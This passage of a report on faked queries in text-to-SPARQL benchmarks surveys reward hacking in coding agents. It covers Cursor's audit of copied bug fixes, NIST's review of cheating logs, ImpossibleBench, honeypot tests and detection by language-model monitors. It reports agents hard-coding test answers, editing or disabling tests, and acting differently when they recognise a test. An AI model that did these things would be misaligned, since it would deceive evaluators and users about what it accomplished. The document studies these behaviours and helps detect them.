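| Method | Mayor typed in | Leipzig typed in | Threshold of 600,000 | Honest queries it may reject | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
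| Comparing results | misses | misses | misses | those with another format or a reasonable second reading | gold query |
| Comparing triple patterns | catches | catches | misses | those with other predicates or a different structure | gold query |
| Comparing identifiers | catches | catches in part | misses | those with other predicates | gold query |
| Changing the query | probably misses | misses | misses | those with conditions that happen not to affect the answer | original graph and a summary of its structure |
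| Judge with the gold query | probably catches | may catch | probably catches | few in FLEX's test | gold query and a second model |
| Round trip | probably catches | may catch | probably catches | those that the model describes badly | second model |
| Invented database | catches if the mayor is fictional | catches if Leipzig isn't the biggest city | catches if the populations differ enough | those that disagree with the model's own mistakes | second model and invented data |
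| Hidden copies | catches if the mayor changes | catches if another city becomes the biggest | catches if the populations change enough | those affected by inconsistent edits or a faulty gold query | gold query and altered data |

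## Comparable shortcuts in programming benchmarks

Programming benchmarks usually grade a program by running it on test inputs and checking the outputs, so a program can pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. Researchers have measured how often models take such shortcuts, whereas Brei and colleagues describe ARUQULA's faked queries without counting them. The measured rates range from under 1% to over 75%, depending heavily on the model, the task and what the agent can see.

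### A function that contains its test answers

Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a number is prime, and the tests try 7, 8 and 9. This function passes all three:

```
def is_prime(n):
    answers = {7: True, 8: False, 9: False}
    return answers[n]
```

The function looks up the input in a short list and returns the stored output. Given 11, or any other number not in the list, it stops with an error. It does no arithmetic, much as the BIND query with the mayor's name reads no data. A function like this exists for any finite set of tests, so the constant-query argument applies here too. New test inputs expose the function in the same way a hidden copy exposes the query.

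Anthropic's system card of May 2025, which Taucher (2025) quotes in an online forum, calls this "hard-coding". (A system card is a developer's published report on a new model.) The card uses "special-casing" for solutions that aren't general enough, such as a function that tests for primes properly but makes an exception for 7.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

An agent can also copy a complete solution. The tasks in SWE-bench and its variants come from real bugs that have since been fixed in public software. The agent gets the old code and a description of the bug, and passes if the project's tests succeed on its changed version. The real fix is often still online for the agent to copy.

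In 2026 Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, checked how often agents copied an existing fix for the bug they were given. Jain describes the check in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read the logs of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. It saw the task and every step but not whether the run had passed. It found that in 57% of the runs, the model had located the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, the model had extracted the fix from the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

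Cursor then deleted the history, blocked internet access except to sites that distribute software packages, and reran the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | Normal access | Restricted access | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
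| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than the older Opus 4.6 with normal access but only 6.0 points higher with restricted access, so restricting access removed more than half of the apparent progress.

The drop on SWE-bench Pro is much smaller than the share of copied fixes. Successful runs with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all runs (63% of 87.1%), but the score fell by 14.1 points. The earlier formula for the effect of fakes on an average score, k × (s − h) / n, gives an estimate of h, the model's success rate on those tasks without copying:

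```
0.549 × (1 − h) = 0.141
              h ≈ 0.74
```

Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed about three quarters of those bugs by itself. This estimate assumes that the restrictions affected nothing else, but they may also have blocked legitimate help, such as documentation, which would make h too low.

Jain doesn't report a human check of the auditor's judgments, but the drops in score don't depend on those judgments. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's CursorBench. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

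One agent in the audit obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the expected error message, which is closer to the case of the typed-in mayor. Jain also observed that shortcut attempts became more common when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping, a pressure similar to SPINACH's rule against stopping after an empty result.

### NIST's review of agent logs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found much lower rates of cheating in older logs from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators have implemented it. NIST's *Background* explains that whether something counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

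NIST divides the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly gives away the solution. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task, for example by writing a query with the mayor hard-coded.

| Benchmark | Intended task | Shortcut | Logs with a successful shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | find a secret string by breaking into a practice system | finding a published solution | 0.3 |
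| SWE-bench Verified | fix a real bug | reading a newer version of the code | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fix a real bug | disabling a check in the code | 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | exploit a particular security flaw | crashing the server in another way | 4.8 |

These are minimum rates because the tool used to find shortcuts may have missed some. In NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each log alongside the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts, then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The team reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful shortcut.

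The averages also hide differences between models. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks (1.0%) by removing checks or adding special logic for the tests. NIST found no such case for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. In one of the five, o4-mini had to fix a bug that caused an assertion (a line that stops the program if a condition is false) to fail. The task description suggested removing duplicate entries, but the model disabled the assertion instead.

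Failed attempts were far more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string from the wording of the challenge, and no guess was right. Guessing works much better for questions about a public knowledge graph, because facts such as the name of Leipzig's mayor are publicly known.

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review logs with AI tools, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the prompt, and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. For text-to-SPARQL, such a rule could forbid constants that the agent should have looked up in the graph.

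NIST and Cursor both studied agents with internet access, yet NIST confirmed only two solutions copied from newer code on SWE-bench Verified. The studies used different benchmarks and detection methods, but the newer models in Cursor's study probably explain much of the difference in results. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro, restricting access lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points.

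*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flaws in their tasks, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. It also found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for log reviewers to judge whether a solution was a shortcut. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and changes the tests to contradict the written task. The agent's instructions give the written task priority over the tests, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. (This is a different Zhong from the one who introduced the SQL test suites in 2020.)

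One task, for example, asks how many integers in a range are divisible by a given number and have equally many odd and even digits. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but a one-off change makes the test require 3. In the conflicting version of a task, the tests require two incompatible results for the same input, so a program can pass only by defeating the comparison.

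GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%.

Only some of these passes resemble hard-coded answers. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. Other solutions made the program's equality check always succeed, or changed a function's answer depending on how many times the tests had called it.

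The researchers then varied the conditions:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The SWE-bench rates above already come from strict instructions, and looser ones raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks only from 54% to 66%.
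- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced shortcuts on SWE-bench to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not special-casing.
- **A way out.** When the agent could flag a faulty task and end the run, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.

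The last result suggests letting text-to-SPARQL agents report that the graph doesn't seem to contain the answer. An agent compensating for bad data, as Brei and colleagues think ARUQULA was, could then report the problem instead of hard-coding the rows.

### Newer models and system cards

Anthropic now reports similar tests in its system cards. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following shortcut rates on impossible tasks. In the computer-use tasks, the model must operate a graphical interface.

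| Model | Tasks | No instruction against shortcuts (%) | With instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | programming | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | programming | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | computer use | 13.3 | 3.8 |

The instruction roughly halved Mythos Preview's rate on the programming tasks but made little difference to Opus 4.6, whose rate on computer use was higher with the instruction. The programming rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If so, Opus 4.6's improvement on the programming tasks amounts to three attempts.

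Anthropic's November card for its newer models also includes a section on impossible tasks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an independent test from the same month that gave current models honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut planted in them. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut least often, in about 10% of runs on average, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at about 30%.

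Fable 5.2's low rate may partly reflect its ability to recognise a test. In one task, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw. The results are very tentative according to peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, but they are a reason to doubt that a low rate on planted shortcuts would hold elsewhere.

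Agents sometimes break a rule against shortcuts even while citing it in their reasoning, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Meyer and Brei likewise complain that models ignore rules. A line forbidding hard-coded answers is easy to add to a text-to-SPARQL prompt and worth including, but the evaluator would still have to check the queries.

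### What the agent copies and what a reader can see

These shortcuts differ from faked queries in ways that affect both the harm they do and how to find them.

| Shortcut | What the agent copies | Had it seen the target? | Can a reader spot it in the submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function with stored outputs | expected test outputs | yes | usually |
| Retrieved bug fix | another programmer's code | yes, once it found the fix | no, the log is needed |
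| Query with an answer found while exploring | rows from an earlier query | the rows, but not the gold result | usually, but not where the answer came from |
| Query with an answer from memory | a remembered fact | no | usually, but not where the answer came from |

A retrieved fix normally works because it is the change the project adopted. The user gets sound software, and only the benchmark score is misleading. The closest equivalent in SPARQL is a gold query that the model reproduces from memory. A query with the mayor's name hard-coded differs because it becomes wrong when the mayor changes.

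Reading the submission works well for detecting blatant shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous shortcuts, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Shortcuts are harder to detect in more complicated submissions. In Zhong and colleagues' study, language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. SPARQL queries are short, which should help the judge, but partial fakes, such as the query with Leipzig typed in, remain hard to spot.

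### Why the rates don't apply to SPARQL

The ImpossibleBench rates come from tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. Most text-to-SPARQL questions have an honest solution, and an agent that finds it doesn't need to fake one. A rate of 76% on impossible tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would hard-code the name of Leipzig's mayor when the graph contains it.

The programming agents could also see the tests, and after a failed submission they received feedback and could try again, up to ten times in all. A SPARQL agent sees the rows its own queries return but never the gold result. Hiding the tests almost eliminated shortcuts in ImpossibleBench, but this doesn't show that faking is rare among SPARQL agents, because the hidden tests demanded wrong outputs that a model would not produce from what it knows. The gold result of a SPARQL query is usually a true fact that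 the model may already know.

Some evidence suggests that the two behaviours are related. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *why do models task game*, reports that models which cheat more often in agent tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The correlation could have another cause, such as the developers' priorities. It also only shows which models do this more, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fake SPARQL results.

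Even the ranking of models by how often they take shortcuts may differ between programming and query benchmarks. GPT-4.1 took so few shortcuts on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 of its successful attempts to classify. But ARUQULA, which ran on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, faked queries often enough that its developers blamed the benchmark.

An evaluator could measure a comparable rate directly by making some SPARQL questions impossible to answer from the graph. For the question about Leipzig's mayor, the evaluator would delete every triple that identifies Burkhard Jung as mayor, keep Jung himself in the graph, and tell the agent to report missing data. A query that still returned him could not have got the answer from the deleted triples. The evaluator could then restore the triples and ask the same question to see how often the agent fakes a query when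 it doesn't need to.
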